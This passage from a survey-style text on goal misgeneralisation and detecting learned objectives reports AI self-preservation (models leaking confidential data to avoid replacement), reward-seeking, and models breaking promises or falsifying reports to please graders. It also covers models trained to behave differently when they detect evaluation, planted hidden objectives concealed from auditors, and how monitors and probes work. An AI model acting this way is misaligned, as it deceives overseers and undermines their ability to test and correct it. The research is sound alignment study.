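Without such levels, several objectives fit the training data once the coin's cell is added back to the state. When the state records only the agent's cell, there are six possible steps, and training fixes the reward for each, so only one reward function fits, and it is the wrong one. With the coin's cell included, there are twelve possible steps, and training covers only six. The coin reward now fits the data, but so do the right-cell reward and every other function that matches the training rewards on those six steps. The richer state makes it possible to learn the intended objective, but the training process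 determines which of these functions the system learns.

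## Which of the fitting objectives training actually produces

Several objectives can fit the same training data, but each training run produces one network with one set of behaviours. If developers could predict which objective training tends to produce, Friedl and colleagues' lemma on goal misgeneralisation would no longer apply.

### CoinRun and the moved coin

In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps over obstacles from the left of a level to the right, where the coin lies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still cleared the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often.

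The corridor example shows why such a small share can be enough. If the coin is in cell 1 on 2% of levels, an agent that always walks right has an average return of 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882, and one that heads for the coin has 0.9. The difference is small, but it always favours heading for the coin, and training can reinforce it over millions of steps. Without those levels, both agents earn the same return, so what an agent learns depends on something other than the reward. "Right" might be easier to learn than "coin", or the wall at the end might take up more of the screen than the coin does. Testing a single pair of goals can't distinguish between these explanations.

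### Mazes with coloured shapes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared many more goals. The agents moved through random 8 × 8 mazes and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. An agent trained on red crosses could learn to go to red things, to crosses or to any object. All three goals earn the same reward in a maze whose only object is a red cross.

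The main analysis covered 108 agents. Twelve were each trained on a single object, one for each combination of colour and shape. The other 96 were copies of those twelve that were trained for a second stage with one of the eight red or black objects as the goal. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Brown and Young then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, drawn from 24 that included a new colour, green, and two new shapes. They ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

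Since these agents had never seen two objects together in training, their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the difference between two scores determines the agent's choice, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agent reached the higher-scored object more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. This average covers about 298 agents, including 190 from a later part of the study, where some mazes contained a second, unrewarded object called a distractor.

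The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences about objects they had never had to compare in training. The 89.73% measures only how well one can predict an agent's choices from its other choices, not from its training.

The preferences did follow the training history, though. Shape usually had more influence than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The balance depended on the particular features. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

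An agent also kept valuing the colour and shape of its first goal after a second stage in which neither appeared. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. In that case, the order of the stages strongly affected the agent's final preferences.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces an agent's 4.8 million network weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training changes them. Each object has a list of features φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. The value of the object to the agent is

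v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of numbers, the same for all agents, that sets how fast each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. The predicted chance that the agent goes to a single object, instead of reaching nothing, is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). With two objects in the maze, the predicted chances of reaching the first, the second and neither are in proportion to exp(v₁), exp(v₂) and 1.

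The simulation has two levels:

1. For each stage of an agent's training, the method adjusts w in small steps that raise the chance of reaching the goal, plus a bonus for unpredictability with weight τ. The second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced.
2. A computer compares the predicted choices with the real ones for many agents, and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w to bring them closer together.

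The method has 57 such settings, which are the same for every agent. Once they are fixed, it can predict an agent's choices from a description of that agent's training alone.

If a stage without distractors runs to completion, the goal's value reaches 1/τ and w stops changing. Brown and Young show that w moves by the shortest path that gives the goal this value. For example, suppose all features gain value equally fast, none affects another, every value starts at 0, and 1/τ is 1.4. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross a value of 0.7 each. If the next goal is a black cross, cross already supplies 0.7 of the 1.4, and the remaining 0.7 is split evenly between black and cross.

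| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.7 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.05 |

Red keeps its value through the second stage because nothing in that stage involves red. Cross gains more value because both goals share it, which leaves less for the new colour to gain. In either order, the colour from the first stage ends up worth twice as much as the colour from the second. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

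The fitted table S also accounts for the difference between crosses and diamonds. In the fitted model, training on one object raises the value of another in proportion to their similarity, which is derived from S. A red cross has a similarity of 12.57 to itself, 7.87 to a blue cross and 3.10 to a red ring. If all values start at 0, training on the red cross therefore gives the blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and the red ring 25%.

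| Goal in training | Same shape, different colour | Same colour, different shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross, 63% | Red ring, 25% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond, 42% | Red ring, 47% |

Like the real agents, the model favours shape after training on red crosses and colour after training on red diamonds, but it understates how strongly the second agent preferred red.

Brown and Young compared their method with simpler ones. The loss in the next table measures the gap between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better.

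| Method | Loss on agents left out of the fitting | Loss on two-stage agents after fitting on one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

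The second column of losses is the most impressive, because the method had data only on agents with one stage of training and still predicted those with two. Early training matters, since a method that uses only the last stage does much worse. The order of the stages matters less than it seems to in individual cases.

The 87.7% falls to 79.0% if we ignore the runs in which an agent reached neither object. Dropping those runs can't change which object the method ranks higher, so the fall must come from a change in which pairs count as near-ties. An agent that reaches one object in 6% of runs and the other in 2% is nearly indifferent if we count every run, but prefers the first object three to one if we count only the runs in which it reached either. The method is evidently worse at predicting preferences between objects that an agent seldom pursues.

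Even scores fitted separately to each agent's own choices leave a loss of 0.092 on the full data, which limits what any such method could achieve. Brown and Young's method has a loss of 0.151 on the same data, so it achieves about 79% of the possible improvement over assigning equal chances to every outcome.

### What carries over from the mazes

Training can consistently favor some fitting objectives over others. In these mazes, a developer who knew the fitted settings would have grounds to expect an agent trained on red crosses to follow shape, so saying only that any fitting objective might emerge would understate what the developer knows. The particular regularities are less likely to carry over than this general finding. Earlier research had found that convolutional networks, the type used here to process images, tend to classify by shape. Brown and Young used one such network and one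 training algorithm, with at most two stages. They also trained each agent with a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run, so they could not tell how much chance affected an individual agent.

The method also requires a list of the features that could matter. Brown and Young built the mazes, so they knew that objects differed only in colour and shape. For a language model, nobody knows which features of a conversation belong on that list, and developers can't train hundreds of copies to find out.

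A later stage of training doesn't remove an unwanted goal that the agent has no chance to pursue in that stage. This seems to hold generally, because it follows from how learning by reward works. If a designer wants crosses and the first stage used red crosses, a second stage with blue crosses leaves the value of red unchanged. In the simulated training, the value of a feature falls when it belongs to a distractor, because the agent loses its reward by going to the distractor. A maze with a blue cross and a red ring would therefore correct the agent. The levels with the moved coin worked in the same way, since the right-hand end was present and earned nothing.

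### The same examples after different reasons

Developers who cannot list the features may still be able to influence which objective training produces by explaining what their examples are meant to teach. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Developers usually train a model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour. Between these stages, Li and colleagues trained the model on many synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, a written description of how the developer wants the model to behave.

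In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used chat transcripts with cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, as fine-tuning data. Someone might have these preferences because cream cheese is affordable, because it is American, or simply as a matter of taste. The researchers wrote one spec that based the preferences on affordability and another that based them on support for America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same transcripts.

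The two copies generalised differently. The copy with the affordability spec consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, none of which appeared in the cheese data. The copy with the other spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues also tested copies trained on the documents but fine-tuned on general instructions instead of the cheese examples. These copies showed the values more weakly, so the cheese examples strengthened the values even though they never mentioned cars or politics.

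The two values disagree on unseen cases, such as the choice between an expensive American car and a cheap import, so this result does not support the view that objectives can differ in their reasons alone. The stated reasons mattered because they led to different verdicts outside the cheese data. The two copies also learned from different evidence, since only their fine-tuning data were identical. The documents supplied the information that the cheese examples lacked, much as a level with a moved coin does in CoinRun. The advantage of documents is that a developer can write down a reason without having to think of every case where it matters.

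Li and colleagues then used a more realistic test, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this through harmful actions such as leaking confidential data. Their spec included an explanation of why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations, very different from the test. Training on both the documents and the examples reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the rate at 48% and 14%, respectively. Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the combined result.

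The wording of the spec also affected what the models learned. After training on a spec that contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced it only to 12%. Badea and Artus had argued that extra rules also need interpreting. The results partly support this, because the extra rules helped less than the explanations did.

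### When the effect fades

A result from two months earlier gives reason for caution. OpenAI's March 2026 post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a different kind of document, fictional scenarios in which an AI system faces a temptation and behaves either well or badly. Tice and colleagues, who created the documents, had found that training on them shifts a model towards the behaviour they depict. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on about 230,000 documents showing good behaviour, another on as many showing bad behaviour, and a third on neither. OpenAI then gave all three reasoning training, which rewards correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding. None had any safety training.

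The effect depended on how far the test was from the documents.

| Test | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios | Good documents gave the best scores and bad documents the worst, with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues had found |
| Chat, including real conversations that tend to draw out deception | Both kinds of document gave similar scores, equal to or above those of the copy with neither |
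| Tasks for agents, including impossible coding problems that invite cheating | No significant difference on average |

On one of the chat tests, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour behaved better than the copy trained on documents about good behaviour. OpenAI has no firm explanation. Reading about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, whether the behaviour described is good or bad. On nearly all the chat tests, further reinforcement learning improved behaviour more than the choice of documents did.

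The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they followed their documents with different training. Li and colleagues used examples of the behaviour the documents explained, and found that the documents achieved little without them. OpenAI used mathematics and code, where the reward rarely depends on whether an AI system behaves well or badly. OpenAI's result therefore suggests that a general expectation about how AI systems behave is easily lost when no later training draws on it. It doesn't show that explanations fail to guide what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

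OpenAI's result still bears on how much developers can expect from the method, because leading models go through a lot of reasoning training. Li and colleagues note that the benefit might not survive large amounts of it. They also found that, with enough fine-tuning data that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost the same low rate of harmful actions without the spec documents. Researchers could test whether the value a model took from the cheese data lasts by giving it the spec documents, then the examples, and then as much reinforcement learning as a commercial model receives.

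### Copies that differ only in their random seed

When more than one objective fits the data, two training runs with the same data, network and algorithm can produce models with different objectives. The random seed determines details such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, and these can affect which objective the model learns.

The best-known evidence on preference models is *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, who trained copies of a preference model on the same comparisons and varied only the random seeds. The copies were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons similar to the training data. But when a language model was trained to produce outputs that one copy scored highly, the copies often gave those outputs different scores. The scores differed more between copies with different pretraining seeds than between copies that shared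 their pretraining and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Using a group of preference models reduced the exploitation of their errors but did not eliminate it.

Pukdee and colleagues' connectivity measure explains why the disagreement appears where it does. Suppose the longer answer in the comparisons usually also cites more sources. One copy might rely mostly on length and another mostly on sources, and both would rank the familiar pairs correctly. If reinforcement learning then produces long answers without any sources, only the first copy scores them highly. Testing each copy on more pairs like the familiar ones would not reveal this difference.

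More recent evidence on seeds concerns the trained model rather than its preference model. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, choose its own reward. After each answer, mostly to questions about itself or about moral dilemmas, the model gave itself a number from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and training reinforced the answers with higher numbers. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Half used one way of asking for the number, and half used another.

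The runs produced very different models. Before training, the model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, some copies claimed to be other models, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, some produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one praised its own answer as a complete draft worthy of full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it is an extreme case, because a reward without criteria rules out almost nothing. The effect of an early accident, such as a high number for an emotional answer, can therefore grow with each round of training. Ordinary rewards constrain a model far more, but the same process could operate on questions they leave open.

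Because results vary with the random seed, the regularities in the mazes are of limited use to a developer. A prediction that holds for most runs helps someone studying training in general, but a developer about to release a model needs to know what that model's own training run produced.

### Why more varied training may favour reward-seeking

In CoinRun, the remedy was to add levels where the competing goals require different actions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, suggests that this remedy may also encourage reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the training process will reward and does that. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait (any pattern in a model's behaviour or reasoning)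 more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, and reward-seeking is one of them.

To illustrate the effect of a fixed budget with invented numbers, suppose training consists of 1,000 episodes. A local skill, such as running right, is useful in only one environment and earns n/(n + 100) of the maximum reward after n episodes of practice. A general strategy is harder to learn and earns n/(n + 400), but practice in one environment helps in all the others.

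| Number of environments | Episodes in each | Reward from a local skill | Reward from the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

As the number of training environments grows, the model practises each local skill less but practises the general strategy as much as before. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produces more reward, so the model shifts towards the general strategy.

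An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, works out a similar idea in more detail. Its toy model divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward (reward-seeking) and those that don't. Each kind has its own skill level, which improves faster the more often the AI uses it, and some of the improvement transfers to other environments. Reward-seeking can dominate even in a single environment if it starts out more effective or if its skill improves much faster. With many environments, it can also dominate from a very low starting frequency. In simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at first, the more environments it needed to dominate, and the relationship was roughly linear on logarithmic scales.

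These results assume that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward, which the post calls unrealistic. One reader pointed out that reasoning about reward might depend entirely on local skill, in which case a model would do better to improve that skill. Another observed that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with reward. Varied training could therefore favour harmless general abilities, or the intended objective, as easily as reward-seeking.

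Even so, moving the coin in the corridor separates the coin reward from the right-cell reward but not from reward-seeking, the objective of getting whatever training rewards. Reward-seeking differs from any correctly specified reward only where the training process rewards the wrong thing, for example because a faulty sensor registers a coin in cell 5 when the coin is in cell 1. The last column of the table assumes that the agent knows about the fault.

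| Objective | Coin in cell 5 | Coin in cell 1 | Coin in cell 1, faulty sensor rewards cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Right | Left | Left |
| Reach the right-hand cell | Right | Right | Right |
| Get whatever training rewards | Right | Left | Right |

Adding levels of the second kind eliminates the agent that always goes right and leaves the other two. Adding levels of the third kind would separate those two, but would reward the wrong one. Whenever a reward-seeker and an honest agent act differently in training, the reward-seeker earns at least as much reward, provided that it is capable enough to work out what is rewarded and that reasoning about reward does not reduce its reward. Under these conditions, adding environments can remove accidental goals but does not make reinforcement learning select against reward-seeking. Developers can still make reward-seeking less likely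 by penalising long reasoning or correcting faults in the reward, and they can influence what the model is like before reinforcement learning begins.

The starting point matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. If training compares 16 attempts at each prompt, a strategy that the model uses in 10% of attempts appears at least once in about 81% of these groups, but one that it uses in 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%. The research group Geodesic calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer" and uses its own toy model to study how earlier training shapes them. The importance of the starting point is a reason to keep working on the documents and examples used in training before reinforcement learning, despite OpenAI's discouraging result.

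Evidence on whether real models become reward-seekers is mixed. A study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of one model sided more with their grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. One result does not refute the other, because the two models had different starting points and training, and the theory gives both factors a role. To test the prediction about variety directly, researchers would have to train the same model with the same computing power on a few environments and on many, then compare how often each version reasons about its reward.

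## Whether tests or internal inspection can show which objective was learned

In the corridor, a reward-seeking agent and an agent that wants the coin act differently when a faulty sensor rewards the wrong cell. Adding such levels to training would reinforce reward-seeking. A test after training can use this difference to tell the agents apart without rewarding either one, as long as the agent being tested believes that the sensor is faulty.

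### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) applies this idea to language models. It measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

Describing the grader's preferences in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about what various parties prefer. The documents never show AI systems acting on these preferences, so a model cannot copy such behavior from them.

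A model's response to a single new belief can fit more than one objective. Suppose a model learns that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts using them instead of loops. Its objective might be to please the grader, or it might be to please users, if it has concluded that they like comprehensions too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions. It started using them because it reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law.

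The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions:

gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

If the two rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative for a model that follows users and 0 for one that ignores both users and the grader.

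Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities. None of the versions had received safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding style choices, two directions, and the six possible pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest version and the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was uneven, and the gap between the grader and users probably shrank on a test that combines coding with moral dilemmas.

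Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
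| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it this behavior. It became honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, although it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. A reward-seeker would behave this way, whereas a model devoted to its developer's wishes would do the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

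### Other explanations for the shift

The gap is useful only if it tracks a model's objective. To check this, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three copies. On three other tests, it did so for only two, and the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers suspect that their training did not fully reverse this.

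They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

A more serious worry is that later versions of o3 may just make more use of the documents. The flat gaps between the other parties do not fully rule this out. If the early version slightly favoured the grader and was neutral between users and the leadership, doubling the influence of every document would widen the first gap and leave the second at zero. Højmark and colleagues found that the late version mentioned the documents' claims more often in its reasoning. The gap in the grader's favour still grew when they counted only runs in which the model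 recalled those claims correctly. But on ten of the tests this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early version's runs, so the comparison is based on few cases.

Fine-tuning might also change more than the intended belief, and all the evidence about o3 comes from a single training run. A negative result is even harder to interpret, because a model that shows no gap, as vigji found with Olmo 3, may not be a reward-seeker, or may not have absorbed or recalled the documents. In the online discussion of *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers expected that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which would detect that the claims conflict with the rest of what they have learned.

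Even a perfect measurement would not separate some objectives. One model might have the grader's approval as its final goal, while another might seek approval only to keep developers from changing a different goal. Both would follow the grader in these tests, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seekers. They would behave differently once no grader could affect them.

### When a model can recognise a test

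A model that knows when it is being tested can defeat a much wider range of tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a theorem about this problem. A hypothesis, in the theorem, specifies how a model would behave in every possible conversation. The model may also receive a signal z, which is anything that correlates with being tested, such as the format of the prompt. The theorem has three assumptions:

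1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of conversations.
2. Under some of the possible hypotheses, the model's behaviour depends on z.
3. Two different hypotheses lead to the same behaviour throughout the evaluation and to different behaviour elsewhere.

No test within the evaluation can therefore tell those two hypotheses apart, because every possible set of test results is equally probable under both. The probability of any conversation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's replies, averaged over the values that z takes during the evaluation. The evaluator's messages have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption, so do the model's replies.

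The third assumption implies most of the conclusion, and the proof does not need the signal. The coin reward and the right-cell reward satisfy the first and third assumptions without it. The signal matters because it makes the obvious remedy, more testing, less effective. Testers can normally rule out a hypothesis by trying a prompt on which it predicts bad behaviour, but a model that detects tests can answer that prompt well in the test and badly in use.

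Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross lava by a bridge. In the evaluation, the bridge always has guardrails. One agent always follows a safe policy, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When the guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

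This also affects Amin and Singh's strategy of choosing environments to reveal an expert's objective. The strategy assumes that the expert would behave the same way if nobody had designed the environments.

The theorem does not apply if the model has no way of telling tests from real use. Santos-Grueiro proves a bound for cases in between:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest gap between how likely any kind of response is in tests and how likely it is in real use. I is the mutual information between the model's input and whether the model is being tested, so it measures how much the input reveals about being in a test. Suppose the only clue is a phrase that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of real conversations. If tests and real conversations are equally common, I is about 0.005, so V is at most 0.1.

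Making tests realistic therefore limits how much a model's average behaviour can change, but it gives little protection against rare events. If one real conversation in a million lets the model disable its monitor, and no test does, I is tiny, yet the model could still disable the monitor in every such conversation.

The theorem also does not address how probable the hypotheses are. Santos-Grueiro argues that training does not reliably exclude models that behave differently in tests, and built one to show this. About 1,500 examples were enough to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to output "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and "comply" when told that it was deployed. It gave the correct output on every new prompt. But the examples taught this switch directly, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would produce such a switch.

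The switch was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model output "comply" for only one of 1,440 prompts meant to signal deployment. It had learned the wording of the announcements rather than the general idea of being tested. This is only partly reassuring, because a tester who imitated deployment with slightly different wording would have missed the switch.

The theorem does not rule out that evidence from inside the model could help, and neither does Friedl and colleagues' result on training that depends only on behaviour. Arvan makes the stronger claim that even such evidence could not help.

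### Inferring a reward function from outputs

Researchers can also treat a language model as the expert in inverse reinforcement learning and look for a reward function that explains its outputs. An early attempt, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), found several reward functions that fitted the same small model. It presented this variety as a strength, since each function might reflect a different human preference. An auditor trying to predict what the model will do next needs to know how much these functions disagree.

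Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure the disagreement. They first trained small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs alone. For each prompt, they paired an output from the trained model with one from the original model, and treated the trained model's output as the preferred one. They assumed that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding:

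R(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + θ₂φ₂(o) + …

Here φ₁(o), φ₂(o) and so on are the numbers that represent output o, and the θs are unknown weights. The method starts with a broad probability distribution over the weights, instead of picking a single best set, and narrows it as the data come in. The remaining width measures ambiguity.

Over five rounds of data, the distribution narrowed each time, and the inferred reward became better at predicting which output came from the trained model. Bou and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to train the original model again. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive or broken text. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. Judged by their use, the later rewards were good enough, whether or not they were the true one.

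The width of the distribution is less trustworthy because, to keep the calculation manageable, the method treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. If one feature records reaching the coin and another records reaching the right-hand cell, and the two always occur together, the data determine only the sum of the two weights.

| | Variance of each weight |
|---|---|
| Before any data | 1 |
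| After 99 measurements of the sum, each with a variance of 1, calculated exactly | 0.50 |
| The same, with the weights treated as independent | 0.01 |

The exact calculation leaves both weights uncertain because the data do not show how to divide the sum between them, but the approximation makes both look nearly certain. A narrowing distribution can therefore hide the ambiguity an auditor is looking for.

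Bou and colleagues also found that the uncertainty rose with distance from the training data (correlation 0.989), so the method can still warn auditors about unfamiliar outputs. But the researchers could check their answer against the true reward, whereas in an ordinary audit nobody knows the model's objective in advance.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

One way to test auditors is to give them a model whose objective only its makers know. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to Højmark and colleagues, Marks's team used synthetic documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model generalised by acting on those preferences. Four human teams then investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe its hidden objective as exploiting systematic biases in reward models while concealing that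 it did so.

Such an objective is hard to find from ordinary training behaviour because the biased outputs earn high scores. Because the objective was planted, auditors can check their findings against a known answer, which the o3 study lacked. Methods from the exercise later informed audits of production models, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released a replica for other researchers to test their methods on.

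Finding a planted objective shows that a method can work. It is weaker evidence that the method would find an objective that no one intended, since this may take a form that auditors don't think to look for. If the method finds nothing in an ordinary model, the model may have no hidden objective, or the method may have missed it.

### Reading and changing internal states

Two networks can give the same answers in every test but compute them differently, so Santos-Grueiro recommends examining internal states as well as outputs. A common tool is the probe, a small model trained to read some fact from a network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input.

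If a probe can read the coin's position from an agent's activations, the agent has the information it needs to tell the coin from the right-hand cell, but it may not use that information. An agent that always walks right could encode the coin's position just because the coin is on the screen. To test whether the agent uses the information, researchers could put the coin in cell 5 and replace the agent's activations with those it has when the coin is in cell 1. A coin-seeking agent should then turn left, while an agent that heads for the right-hand cell should keep walking right.

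*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports both behavioural tests and internal inspection of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, as it navigated a grid. Probes could decode the agent's position, the goal's position and parts of the agent's plan, but swapping activations did not reliably change the agent's behaviour.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) found a similar contrast for choices of action, which are closer to behaviour than goals are. A readout of the model's internal state while it reasoned could predict how strongly it favoured one action over the others, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Adding a pattern associated with a particular action to that state produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same share as adding a random pattern of equal size.

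The failure shows that a readable representation may be no help in controlling a model. It does not show that the state is irrelevant to the model's choices, because the researchers changed only some layers and directions. They also knew of no direction that steers this model, so they could not check that their method could work.

Interventions on a model's representation of its grader have worked better. Højmark and colleagues summarise tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is evidence that the representation drives some choices. But the affected choices were mostly habits of style and presentation, according to passages from Anthropic's report that a reader quotes in the discussion of *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*. Suppressing the representation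 did not cause a large increase in misaligned behaviour. The model usually seemed to represent a grader without tailoring its behaviour to it.

A model's activations can also reveal what it leaves out of its written reasoning. In training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading them found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of cases, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

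Sceptics can reply that activations need interpreting just as behaviour does. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that information about later events in a story may reflect planning, or may just be useful for predicting the next word. An intervention meant to affect one thing may also affect others. Researchers also label features from a finite number of examples, so a feature that responds to every coin in the data might respond to any round yellow object.

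Even a perfect intervention would leave some ambiguities. Changing the coin signal would affect a rational planner rewarded for getting the coin in the same way as an anti-rational planner with the reversed reward. To tell them apart, researchers would have to identify which part of the system represents value and which part does the planning, which also requires assumptions.

Internal evidence can be useful even when it needs interpretation. Suppose a network's behaviour makes it equally likely to be coin-seeking or right-going, and that swapping the coin signal changes the direction of 90% of coin-seeking networks but only 10% of right-going ones. If the swap changes this network's direction, the probability that it seeks the coin rises from 50% to 90%. Researchers could estimate those two rates using models with planted objectives, because they already know what those models seek. The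 accuracy of these estimates would depend on whether objectives that arise by accident leave the same internal traces as planted ones.

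## What confusing two objectives costs, and how to act under the ambiguity

When several objectives still fit the evidence, developers have to choose one or decide how the system should act without knowing which is right. Regret is the return lost under the intended objective when they choose wrongly. In the chain of three states, using the shaped reward function R₂ in place of R₁ causes no regret, because the two rank all policies alike. Using the right-cell reward in place of the coin reward causes no regret on the training levels, but when the coin is in cell 1 the regret is 0.9, the whole available return. Most real cases lie between these, so researchers have looked for a distance between reward functions that tracks regret.

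### Why numerical distance misleads

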